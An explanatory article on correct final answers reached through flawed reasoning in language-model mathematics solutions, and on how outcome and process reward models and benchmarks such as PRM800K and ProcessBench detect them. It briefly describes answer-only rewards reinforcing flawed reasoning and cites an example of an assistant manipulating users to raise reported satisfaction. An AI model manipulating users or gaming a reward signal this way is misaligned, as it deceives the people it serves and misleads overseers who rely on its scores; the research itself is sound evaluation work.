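# Correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning as a test of step verifiers

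## What the test is and why it separates step checkers from answer predictors

Language models solve mathematics problems step by step, and a step verifier is another model that judges whether each step is valid. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of several solutions and to reward a model during training. Both uses depend on the verifier examining the reasoning, but it may instead predict whether the final answer is right. Sound reasoning usually leads to a right answer and flawed reasoning to a wrong one, so it is hard to tell from ordinary solutions which of the two a verifier is doing. It is easier to tell from solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer.

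Suppose a problem asks for a probability in lowest terms, and a model writes:

1. There are 64 equally likely outcomes and 16 of them are favourable, so the probability is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 in the numerator against the 6 in the denominator.
3. The answer is 1/4.

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. The same step turns 16/63 into 1/3, which is wrong. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when this kind of cancellation gives the right answer. If the numerator has digits a and b and the denominator has digits b and c, cancelling b preserves the fraction's value only when (10a + b) × c = a × (10b + c). For 16/64, both sides equal 64. The condition holds trivially for fractions such as 22/22, but only four fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators satisfy it: 16/64,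 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

People miss this sort of error too. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells how a lecturer cancelled the 6s in front of an engineering class and no student commented for more than a minute and a half.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning a "false positive", because it passes a check of the final answer. "False-positive solution" is less ambiguous, since "false positive" can also mean any bad solution that a verifier wrongly accepts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses "false positive" in both senses.

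A solution's final answer can be right or wrong whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. In the data for *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts give each solution one label for the final answer and another for the solution as a whole.

| Final answer | Reasoning | What a step verifier should do | What an answer predictor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Accept | Accept |
| Wrong | Flawed | Reject | Reject |
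| Right | Flawed (a false-positive solution) | Reject | Accept |
| Wrong | Sound | Accept the steps | Reject |

The last row is nearly empty because valid steps from a correct reading of the problem lead to a correct answer. The few solutions in that row are mostly there because of errors elsewhere, such as a wrong reference answer or a checking program that cannot match "4pi" to "4π".

An answer predictor therefore gets the first two rows right without examining any steps. Imagine 100 solutions, of which 50 are sound with right answers, 45 are flawed with wrong answers, and 5 are false-positive solutions. A perfect answer predictor scores 95% on this set even though it misses every false-positive solution. If the test contains only solutions with right answers, the predictor accepts them all, flawed and sound alike, so its verdicts give no information about the reasoning.

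### The models involved

The policy model writes the solutions. A step is whatever stretch of a solution the researchers choose to judge as a unit, usually a line or a short paragraph. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy model to start each step on a new line. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models break up their text inconsistently, so they used a language model to divide the solutions again into logically complete steps.

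An outcome reward model (ORM) is an answer predictor by design, and it gives one score to a whole solution. To train one, developers sample many solutions, compare each final answer with the reference and teach the ORM to predict the result. As Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison misgrades false-positive solutions, so the solution with the cancelled 6s would be labelled correct in the training data.

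A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. In Lightman and colleagues' version, people labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM learned to predict the label from the problem and the solution up to that point. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out that some researchers instead define a PRM as a model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. Monte Carlo labels, which developers get by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many succeed, push a PRM towards estimating this likelihood.

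The two meanings give opposite results for the fraction. Step 2 is invalid, but once it has produced 1/4, the chance of a correct final answer is close to 100%. A PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success could score the step highly, and its estimate would be accurate.

A critic model is a general language model prompted to find errors. Zheng and colleagues ask it for the number of the earliest paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. A critic model can write out an analysis before giving its verdict, whereas a typical PRM reads the solution once and outputs numbers.

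### From step scores to a verdict

Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of the fraction solution 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, where each score is meant to be the probability that the step is correct. Some uses require combining these scores into one. In Best-of-N, for example, the policy model writes N solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the one that the verifier scores highest.

The product of the step scores is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.09, and the minimum is 0.10. Either way, the bad step gives the whole solution a low score, as it should if a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. An average would give 0.65 and largely hide the problem.

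The product and the minimum of the step scores differ more on long solutions. Twenty steps scored 0.97 each have a product of about 0.54, while five such steps have a product of about 0.86. The minimum is 0.97 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues use the product and note that it slightly penalises solutions with more steps, though the choice made little difference in their experiments.

In tests of step verifiers, the verifier often has to identify the first wrong step as well as give the solution a low overall score. The usual method is to set a threshold and flag the first step that scores below it. With the same scores, a verifier might flag step 2 at a threshold of 0.5 but flag nothing at 0.05, which lets the solution pass.

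The threshold is thus part of the verifier under test, and researchers have to choose it. For PRMs that output raw scores, Zheng and colleagues pick the value that works best on their set of grade-school problems and use it on the harder sets too. When Lightman and colleagues use a large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they count a step as incorrect if the PRM assigns a negative label more than 20% probability. They chose this low threshold because their PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels.

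Gadetsky and colleagues use a formula that needs no threshold. It finds the probability that the first error is at a given step by multiplying the probability that this step is wrong by the probabilities that all earlier steps are right. For the fraction, this gives 0.05 for step 1, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 for step 2, and roughly 0.01 for step 3. The remaining 0.0855 is the probability of no error, which equals the earlier product score.

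Researchers ask for the first error because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does the algebra properly with 2, it is hard to say whether those later steps count as correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the question by labelling the solution up to a given step instead of the step alone. This works because once an error has occurred, every longer stretch of the solution contains it.

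Requiring the verifier to identify the wrong step also shows whether it rejected a solution for the right reason. A verifier could reject the fraction solution because it wrongly marks the count of outcomes in step 1 as an error. Exact-step accuracy is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier correctly identifies the first wrong step, so this rejection would not count as a success.

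### What counts as a flaw

Jia and colleagues count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The second condition matters most for false-positive solutions. If a solution cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, the equation is true but the inference is invalid, so a verifier that checked only the truth of each equation would miss the error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues sort flaws into four types. In an example of a calculation error, a solution gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. A logical error can be an unsupported assumption, as when one solution assumes f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1 and proceeds to the answer. Conceptual errors include misread notation and misapplied theorems. *PRIME* gives a simpler example, in which a solution finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr. The result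 is 4π, which is also the area, but at radius 3 the same method would give 6π instead of 9π.

Their remaining type is the jump in reasoning, where the solution leaves out necessary steps. One response to a competition problem gives the final answer with no intermediate calculation. Such a solution may contain no false statements, but it does not justify its answer. Zheng and colleagues likewise count missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity.

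Some cases are open to dispute. For example, a solution might state in passing that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) and never use the claim. Wang and colleagues, in the false-positives study, let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. That seems right for the remark about 91, but the wording is loose because every false-positive solution reaches the right answer despite its errors. A tighter rule would excuse an error only if the answer does not depend on that step. This would excuse the remark about 91 but not the cancellation, which directly produces the answer 1/4.

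Omissions are harder to judge. An expert who reads "by symmetry" may fill in the argument, while a stricter reader wants it written down. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to accept a step only if the reader could easily verify its computations. Wang and colleagues, in *PRIME*, instead instruct the grading model to presume the process correct until it finds a fundamental error. Careful graders following these different instructions could disagree about the same terse solution.

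Some solutions contain errors that the model later corrects. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a grading prompt that judges whether a step is correct in itself, even if the later reasoning reaches the right answer, so a step with a fundamental flaw that the solution later has to repair is marked incorrect. This is a reasonable way to label a step but is less suitable for a whole solution, because the argument that remains after the correction may be sound, and many teachers would give it full marks. Jia and colleagues treat self-correction separately from their main definition.

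These choices affect the false-positive share, which is the percentage of answer-correct solutions that are false-positive solutions. For the same set of solutions, the share will be higher under a strict rule on omissions than under a lenient one.

### Why the verifier must also accept sound solutions

A verifier that rejected everything would catch every false-positive solution but be useless, so the test also needs sound solutions and a score that falls when the verifier rejects them.

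Zheng and colleagues compute one accuracy, a, on flawed solutions, where the verifier must name the first wrong step, and another, b, on sound solutions, where it must report no error. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b). A verifier with 90% on flawed solutions and 10% on sound ones has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. A verifier that flags an error in every solution has zero accuracy on the sound ones, so it scores zero.

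The combined score is a weak test of step checking because its flawed group includes solutions with wrong answers as well as false-positive solutions, and a wrong answer is itself a clue that some step failed. A verifier could score fairly well on the whole group while missing most of the false-positive solutions. Comparing false-positive solutions with sound solutions is more informative because both have correct final answers, so the verifier can't use the answer to tell them apart.

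### Training with an answer-only reward

The same blind spot appears when developers train the policy model by reinforcement learning. The policy model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the reference, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward is simple and easy to compute wherever an automatic check exists. Training then makes solutions with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If two solutions out of eight match, the average reward is 0.25, so each of the two has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.75 and each of the other six has −0.25. One of the two may be a careful derivation and the other may cancel the 6s, but training reinforces both equally. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can reinforce incorrect reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*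 (2026) lists poor credit assignment among its weaknesses, since a single reward at the end doesn't show which step deserved it. A step verifier could in principle separate the two matching solutions, but only if it scores the cancelled 6s lower than the careful derivation.

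## The first measurements, on school and competition problems (2022–2023)

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared training language models on final answers with training them on steps, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They counted wrong final answers and reasoning errors separately, and paid people to check the reasoning in solutions whose answers were right. Their measure of reasoning errors, which they call trace error, is the false-positive share.

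In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, and the question is how far short he fell. He sold 65, so the shortfall is 55. One model subtracted the four sales from 120 and wrongly got 65. It then treated 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted that from 120, so the two mistakes cancelled out and it reached the correct answer of 55.

### How people marked the errors

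Raters saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Of 91 candidates, 21 qualified as raters by finding the mistake in at least three of four test solutions. For each of ten systems, the researchers collected two ratings of solutions with correct final answers to 200 problems.

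The two ratings agreed on 87% of these solutions, but raters accepted most solutions and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.34. Kappa for finding the first wrong step was 0.915 on the solutions collected for training, many of which had wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually goes with a clear-cut mistake, while errors in solutions with correct answers are subtler. Some of the marked errors were not errors. The researchers printed five randomly chosen examples from one system and disagreed with the rater on one, where the only fault was a blank line before the final answer.

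### What lowered the false-positive share

All ten systems used the same 70-billion-parameter language model as a base. The researchers either prompted it with five worked examples or fine-tuned it on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. They then trained some policy models further. In the answer-only version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate ones with the right answer. In the other versions, they used an ORM or a PRM to select what it would imitate.

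At test time, each policy model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. For majority voting, the researchers chose the most common answer and a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and then chose its highest-scoring solution.

| Training of the policy model | Choice of solution | False-positive share (both raters reject – either rejects) | Wrong final answers |
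|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, then answer-only | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions, then answer-only | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Prompted, then answer-only | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Human solutions, then answer-only | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
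| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Prompted, then ORM-guided | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then ORM-guided | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then PRM-guided | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the 14.0% comes from earlier work on a different model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had only been prompted with examples. The 3.4% is from the DeepMind system that used an ORM both in training and to choose solutions. The paper's conclusion attributes it to fine-tuning on human solutions and choosing with a PRM, but in the results that system's error is 3.5%. Out of 200 solutions, 3.4% is about seven, and the raters disagreed about many of the solutions, so the differences between the five systems with errors from 3.4% to 4.4% are too small to rank them.

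Comparisons that hold the policy model fixed are more informative. For the model fine-tuned on human solutions, choosing with an ORM instead of a majority vote cut the share from 11.4% to 4.4%. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the share fell from 4.8% to 0.6%.

The evidence on training is weaker. Among the prompted models, replacing answer-only training with ORM-guided training lowered the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, but the share of solutions that both raters rejected rose from 2.1% to 2.6%. The apparent improvement comes entirely from solutions that only one rater rejected. Uesato and colleagues also write that every model trained directly on final answers had a high share of flawed reasoning, at least 12.4%, but their results include one at 3.7%. That model had started from human solutions and used an ORM to choose among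 its outputs.

### Why answer labels were nearly enough on GSM8K

The ORM removed surprisingly many false-positive solutions for a model trained only on final answers. In the second stage of selection, all the candidates have the same final answer, so an ORM that only predicted answers would have no basis for choosing among them.

The researchers also compared the ORM's judgements directly with human step labels. The ORM scores every step, although in training all steps of a solution carry the same label, based on the final answer. On 162 solutions with 913 steps, the ORM agreed with the human labels 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time.

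Part of this gap would arise anyway. If a solution first goes wrong at step 5 and ends in a wrong answer, the human label for step 2 is "correct" and the answer-based label is "incorrect". An ORM scores step 2 without access to the later mistake, so a favourable score matches the human label.

The last step is a better test, because the two labels differ there only for false-positive solutions. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM was closer to the human labels at that step too. It must therefore have tended to reject false-positive solutions, even though it was trained on labels that marked such solutions correct. The whole set had only 162 solutions, so this result is based on a small number of cases.

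Their explanation is that it is easier for an ORM to learn to recognize correct steps than to work out the final answer internally. This is possible on GSM8K because a wrong step in a school problem seldom leads to the right number. Solutions with bad steps are therefore nearly always labelled "incorrect" in the training data, and the few false positives do little to weaken the pattern.

The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. If a flawed method often succeeds, an ORM may learn to score it highly. As an example from outside mathematics, they describe an assistant that manipulates its users, which could raise the users' reported satisfaction.

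The comparison between the ORM and the PRM was also not a strong test of what human step labels can add. The researchers had labels for only 1,560 solutions to train the PRM, so they initialized it with the trained ORM's parameters, which made the two models somewhat similar from the start.

### PRM800K and what it left out

Six months later, OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale and for harder problems. Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for MATH, a set of competition problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could mark ambiguous steps neutral, such as those that were valid but a poor idea or subtly misleading. The researchers used the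 labels only up to the first incorrect step.

The labellers mostly worked on "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the project's best PRM at the time rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. This made good use of their time, because the PRM must have missed at least one error in each solution, so the human labels were sure to correct it somewhere.

This method can't find false-positive solutions, because it relies on wrong final answers as an easily checked sign that the PRM has missed a mistake. Most of the errors in PRM800K therefore come from solutions with wrong final answers, and PRMs that other developers later trained on the dataset learned from the same imbalance.

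The main comparison used Best-of-N with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM's choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI stressed in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that training on steps did better "even when judged by outcomes".

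However, the comparison used only final answers, so choosing a false-positive solution counted as a success for the PRM. The 78.2% is good evidence that the PRM finds right answers, but it doesn't measure how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

The announcement also describes OpenAI training a model by rewarding each correct step. But in the study, the reward models only chose among finished solutions, and the policy model received no reinforcement learning. Training on PRM scores is a separate experiment, which researchers have studied more closely since 2025.

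### Separating out the harm from false-positive solutions

The 5.8-point lead has several possible causes. The ORM was trained on 100 random samples per problem, while the PRM was trained on a set about a tenth as large, made up mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The PRM's labels also marked where each error was. And the ORM's training data included the false-positive solutions, misgraded as correct, that Lightman and colleagues had warned about.

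They could not afford enough human labels to test these causes one at a time. Instead they used their large PRM as a stand-in for the human labellers and trained small reward models on its judgements. The small models were similar in design to GPT-4, but their initial training had used roughly 200 times less computation. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

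- **Step labels from the large PRM.** Each step is correct or incorrect, up to the first step that the large PRM rejects.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** The whole solution is correct only if the large PRM accepts every step.
- **Outcome labels from answer checking.** The whole solution is correct if its final answer matches the reference.

If the large PRM catches the bad step in the solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64, its step labels mark step 2 as incorrect. Its outcome label is also "incorrect" but doesn't show where the error is. The answer check labels the solution "correct" because the final answer, 1/4, is right.

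The two small ORMs saw the same solutions and received one label for each, so the difference in their performance should come from the solutions on which the large PRM and the answer check disagree. Among these, the large PRM ought to judge better mainly on false-positive solutions. Comparing the small PRM with the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels shows the benefit of knowing where the error is.

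Lightman and colleagues tested the small models by having them choose among up to 500 solutions. They report that the ORM trained on labels from the large PRM was "noticeably more effective" than the one trained on labels from answer checking. The small PRM beat both at every amount of training data. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over three training runs and does not state the percentages, so the order of the three methods is clearer than the size of the harm from answer-checking labels.

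The paper attributes the gap between the two ORMs to the large PRM's better labels for false-positive solutions. That is the most likely reason, but the comparison does not fully isolate it. The large PRM must sometimes accept a solution with a wrong answer, which the answer check would catch, and sometimes reject a sound one. Such mistakes would normally make its labels less useful, so false-positive solutions may do more harm than the gap suggests. A direct test would have changed only the labels of the false-positive solutions.

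Even here, the score was the percentage of right final answers, so avoiding false-positive solutions did not earn the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels a higher score, yet it did better. Training an ORM to label false-positive solutions correct therefore seems to make it worse at finding right answers. For example, an ORM that learns to score cancelling the 6s in 16/64 highly may also do so in 16/63, where the answer is wrong.

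Lightman and colleagues were unsure which outcome reward model (ORM) made the fairer comparison. Training an ORM by checking final answers is the more obvious form of outcome training, but it rewards false positives, solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and they thought MATH arguably exaggerates this weakness. They preferred the ORM trained on labels from the large process reward model (PRM) because they thought it better represented fields where false positives are rarer, but they left readers to decide for themselves.

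### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams' results differ clearly on final-answer correctness, the only measure both used. With the policy model that had learned from human solutions, Uesato and colleagues found 14.8% wrong answers using the ORM and 14.1% using the PRM. The OpenAI study found 27.6% using the ORM and 21.8% using the PRM.

Lightman and colleagues point to three differences: a more capable base model, harder problems and far more step labels. They think the labels matter most. PRM800K has about 80 times as many as the DeepMind team used for training, and the curves from the small-scale experiment suggest that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels. That would explain the DeepMind result, since the team's PRM dataset was small. The base model probably matters less, because step labels also had an advantage in OpenAI's small models.

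Problem difficulty affects how often the answer check is wrong about the reasoning. The DeepMind team argued that mathematics has few flawed solutions that reach the right answer, whereas the OpenAI team thought them unusually prominent in MATH. Both could be right about the problems they studied. Uesato and colleagues tried their models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, but every model got more than 60% of the answers wrong and no form of training stood out. They did not report the false-positive share for these problems.

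The teams also chose solutions differently. An ORM can agree with most step labels and still overrate a few bad solutions. Lightman and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions, which tends to select one of those few. The DeepMind team used only 96 solutions and added up the scores of those that reached the same answer before choosing, so one overrated solution mattered less. This can only be part of the explanation, because Lightman and colleagues also tried weighting votes by the reward model's scores and saw no noticeable improvement.

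DeepMind's human ratings show directly that an ORM can favour sound solutions among those with the right answer, at least on school problems. OpenAI's results show that training on step labels makes a reward model better at selecting right answers on harder problems. These results don't contradict DeepMind's finding about reasoning, because OpenAI did not have people check the solutions that its reward models chose.

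OpenAI's evidence from outside MATH has the same limit. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams, selecting solutions with the PRM gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later compared ORMs and PRMs across 14 domains and disputed the common belief that PRMs are better. It attributed that belief mainly to evidence from mathematics and related subjects.

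The explanation based on false-positive solutions depends on how common such solutions are in competition mathematics. The DeepMind team had measured their share on GSM8K, but Lightman and colleagues did not report it for MATH.

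## How often competition solutions reach the right answer through an error

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team published ProcessBench, a dataset of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, if there was one. The team built it to test step verifiers, but the marks also show how many solutions with right answers contain a mistake. They provide the missing false-positive share for MATH, along with shares for two harder sets of problems.

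The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two collections that reach Olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. A language model then compared each final answer with the reference answer. The researchers took 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for every other set.

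The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam for the task. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them until three agreed on the first wrong step or agreed that there was no error. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three annotators agreed, and the overall discard rate was about 30%. They also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no marked error.

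| Problem set | Models used | False-positive solutions among those with right answers | False-positive share | First three annotators agreed (flawed solutions) | First three annotators agreed (sound solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 10 | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 8 | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

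On Omni-MATH, a solution with the right answer was slightly more likely to be flawed than sound. On GSM8K, the share of right-answer solutions that were flawed is close to the 3.4% to 4.4% that the DeepMind team had found for its better systems. With 500 solutions in a set, the share could be off by about four percentage points either way by chance, which is much less than the differences between the sets.

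### Why these are not natural frequencies

Someone who sampled solutions from a single model and checked them all would probably get different numbers.

The false-positive share counts only solutions with right answers, so taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers does not itself distort it. But this sampling does change how common false positives are in the whole set. They make up 259 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench. A model with the same false-positive share would write about 104 false positives per 1,000 solutions if it answered 20% of these problems correctly, and about 414 if it answered 80% correctly.

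The researchers also spread their sample across models so that neither the weakest nor the strongest dominated. This can change the share of right answers that are false positives. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of problems correctly and 20% of those answers are false positives, while a weak model answers 20% correctly and 60% of those are false positives. If both attempt every problem, 28% of their combined right answers are false positives. If a researcher instead takes equal numbers of right answers from each model, the share is 40%.

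The discarded solutions are a bigger source of uncertainty. Agreement is harder to reach on flawed solutions than on sound ones because annotators must also agree on where the first error is. If two annotators choose step 3, two choose step 5 and one finds no error, the solution is discarded even though four of the five think it is flawed. The agreement rates in the table fit this explanation, although the rates for flawed solutions also include those with wrong answers. The discards therefore probably removed more flawed solutions than sound ones and made the share too low.

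Suppose the researchers discarded 30% of the right-answer solutions in each set. The share of flawed solutions in Omni-MATH before discarding would be about 36% if all the discarded solutions were sound, and about 66% if all were flawed. For GSM8K, the range would be about 2% to 32%. The Omni-MATH share is therefore higher than the GSM8K share even under these extreme assumptions, but the order of the sets in between remains uncertain.

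Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error labels may be wrong, especially on the Olympiad-level problems. The count could also be off if the language model that checked final answers marked a wrong one as correct. Annotators would rightly find an error in that solution, and it would be miscounted as a right answer reached through flawed reasoning.

### Choosing from up to 256 solutions

Developers often sample many solutions and select one, so flawed solutions would matter less if the selection removed them. In their February 2025 false-positives study, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China had people check the solutions that such methods selected.

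The policy models were three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised for mathematics. The problems were 100 from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH, and 90 from the 2022–2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In some experiments, an outcome reward model chose among complete solutions, by taking the highest-scoring one (Best-of-N) or by a vote weighted by its scores. In others, a process reward model guided a search that built each solution step by step.

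The researchers report two accuracies. Automatic accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the chosen solution has the right answer. Manual accuracy is the percentage on which it also passed the human check, so it equals automatic accuracy multiplied by one minus the false-positive share.

Both accuracies generally rose as the number of samples grew, but the gap between them persisted, both for the ORM's choices on AIME and for the PRM-guided search on MATH. Giving the reward models more solutions to choose from therefore did not solve the problem. The reward models may still have been useful against flawed solutions, since Wang and colleagues did not compare these choices with a majority vote, as the DeepMind team had.

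In the fuller version of their study, from November 2025, Wang and colleagues used Best-of-256 with two 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had an automatic accuracy of 27.8% and a false-positive share of 16.0%, which works out at 25 right answers, 4 of them through flawed reasoning. A related model trained with an answer-only reward had 30.0% and 25.9%, or 27 right answers, 7 of them through flawed reasoning. The second model leads by two problems on automatic accuracy but trails 20 to 21 after the human check. With so few flawed solutions, neither difference is good evidence about which model is better.

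### How errors survived to a right answer

Logical errors were the most common of the four types of flaw. Some other examples show that a mistake can go unnoticed when many different calculations lead to the same answer. In one, the task was to find the last digit of the "superfactorial" of 4, a tower of powers with 24 copies of 24. The solution used only four copies, but its answer was right because any tower of two or more 24s ends in 6.

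The miscalculated sum of cube roots mentioned earlier is similar, because the answer depended only on the sum's whole-number part, which is 3 for both the wrong sum and the right one.

This example also shows how hard it is to apply the study's leniency towards minor errors that don't affect the answer. Correcting the cube roots would leave the answer unchanged, yet the paper presents the solution as a false positive. A more lenient annotator could reasonably have accepted it, and the paper gives no agreement rate to show how often annotators disagreed on such cases.

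The later version adds that annotators should accept a solution if the model corrects its own mistake. This makes the rule more lenient towards models that often check their work.

Wang and colleagues also examined whether models represent false-positive solutions differently from others. They projected the internal activations that Llama and Qwen models produced for each solution onto two dimensions. Sound solutions and those with wrong answers fell into fairly distinct regions, while false-positive solutions were scattered across both, slightly more often near the wrong ones. A verifier that relied on the same broad features would struggle to identify them. However, the projection discards most of the information in the activations, so a verifier might still find a difference in the full activations.

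### Why counting any right answer inflates accuracy most

Researchers often report pass@N, the percentage of problems for which at least one of N samples has the right answer. They use it to estimate how well a model could do if its best solution were always chosen. In the Microsoft study, pass@N had a substantially higher false-positive share than Best-of-N. The gap between the two measures was large when a program checked the answers and smaller when people checked the reasoning.

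Pass@N gives a model credit if even one of its N samples has the right answer, including a sample that got there by luck. Let s be the chance that a sample is a sound solution with the right answer, and f the chance that it is a false positive, which reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. If the samples are independent, the chance of credit under an automatic check is 1 − (1 − s − f)^N, while the chance that at least one sample is sound is only 1 − (1 − s)^N.

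On an easy problem, the chance of getting credit and the chance of finding a sound solution both quickly approach 100% as the number of samples grows, so false positives make little difference. On a problem that the model cannot solve soundly, if each sample has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer through flawed reasoning, the chance of credit rises from 1% with one sample to about 92% with 256, while the chance of a sound solution stays at zero. Even a program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get credit for about 23% of AIME problems at pass@256.

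Best-of-N is less vulnerable to lucky answers than pass@N, because it counts only the solution the reward model scores highest, while pass@N counts a right answer in any sample. With f at 1%, typically only two or three of the 256 solutions would have the right answer. The reward model could still choose one of them if it overrates the flawed argument.

*Pass@N* overestimates what better selection could achieve, because some of the problems it counts have no sound solution to select. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reaches a related conclusion for programming, where unit tests replace the answer check and can pass faulty code. If a developer keeps sampling until a program passes, the accepted program is sound with probability s/(s + f), where s is the chance that a sample is sound and passes, and f is the chance that it is faulty and passes. The paper concludes that such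 a limit applies however much computation the developer uses.

### A count above 50% on 7–8B models

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a much higher estimate, with flawed reasoning in 50–69% of correct outputs from three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 10,734 solutions covered GSM8K, science questions, and questions that require combining facts from several documents. On GSM8K alone, the figures were 44.3% for Mistral, 59.2% for Llama and 62.7% for Qwen.

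These rates are far above the 3.5% in ProcessBench, and the choice of models can't explain the gap. ProcessBench includes solutions by the same two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its GSM8K set has 28 sound solutions from these two and only seven false positives from all twelve models. Even if these two had written all seven, false positives would make up just 20% of their solutions with correct answers. The solutions discarded because annotators disagreed might raise this figure, but annotators agreed more often on GSM8K than on any other set.

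The two studies measured different things. In Advani's main method, language models score each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. A solution counts as flawed if its average is below 0.8, so the classification depends on the solution's length as well as its errors. With one wrong step, a four-step solution averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution averages 0.8 and passes. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step also averages 0.75.

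Averaging the step scores should make the count of flawed solutions too low for longer solutions, because one wrong step may not lower the average enough. ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions have about five steps on average, so judges would have to deduct more than one full point before a solution of that length counted as flawed. The high figures must come from judges who marked down many steps.

One likely reason is that, under the prompt in the paper's appendix, a step passes only if it is "fully and correctly supported" by a given context, so a valid step could fail if it used a fact or calculation that the context did not contain. The highest average, 67.9%, was on the questions that combine several documents, where a model might well supply a true fact from memory. But the prompt allows only "Yes" or "No", while the main text describes three-level scoring. The appendix also names different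 judge models and a different sampling temperature, so it is unclear which procedure produced the figures.

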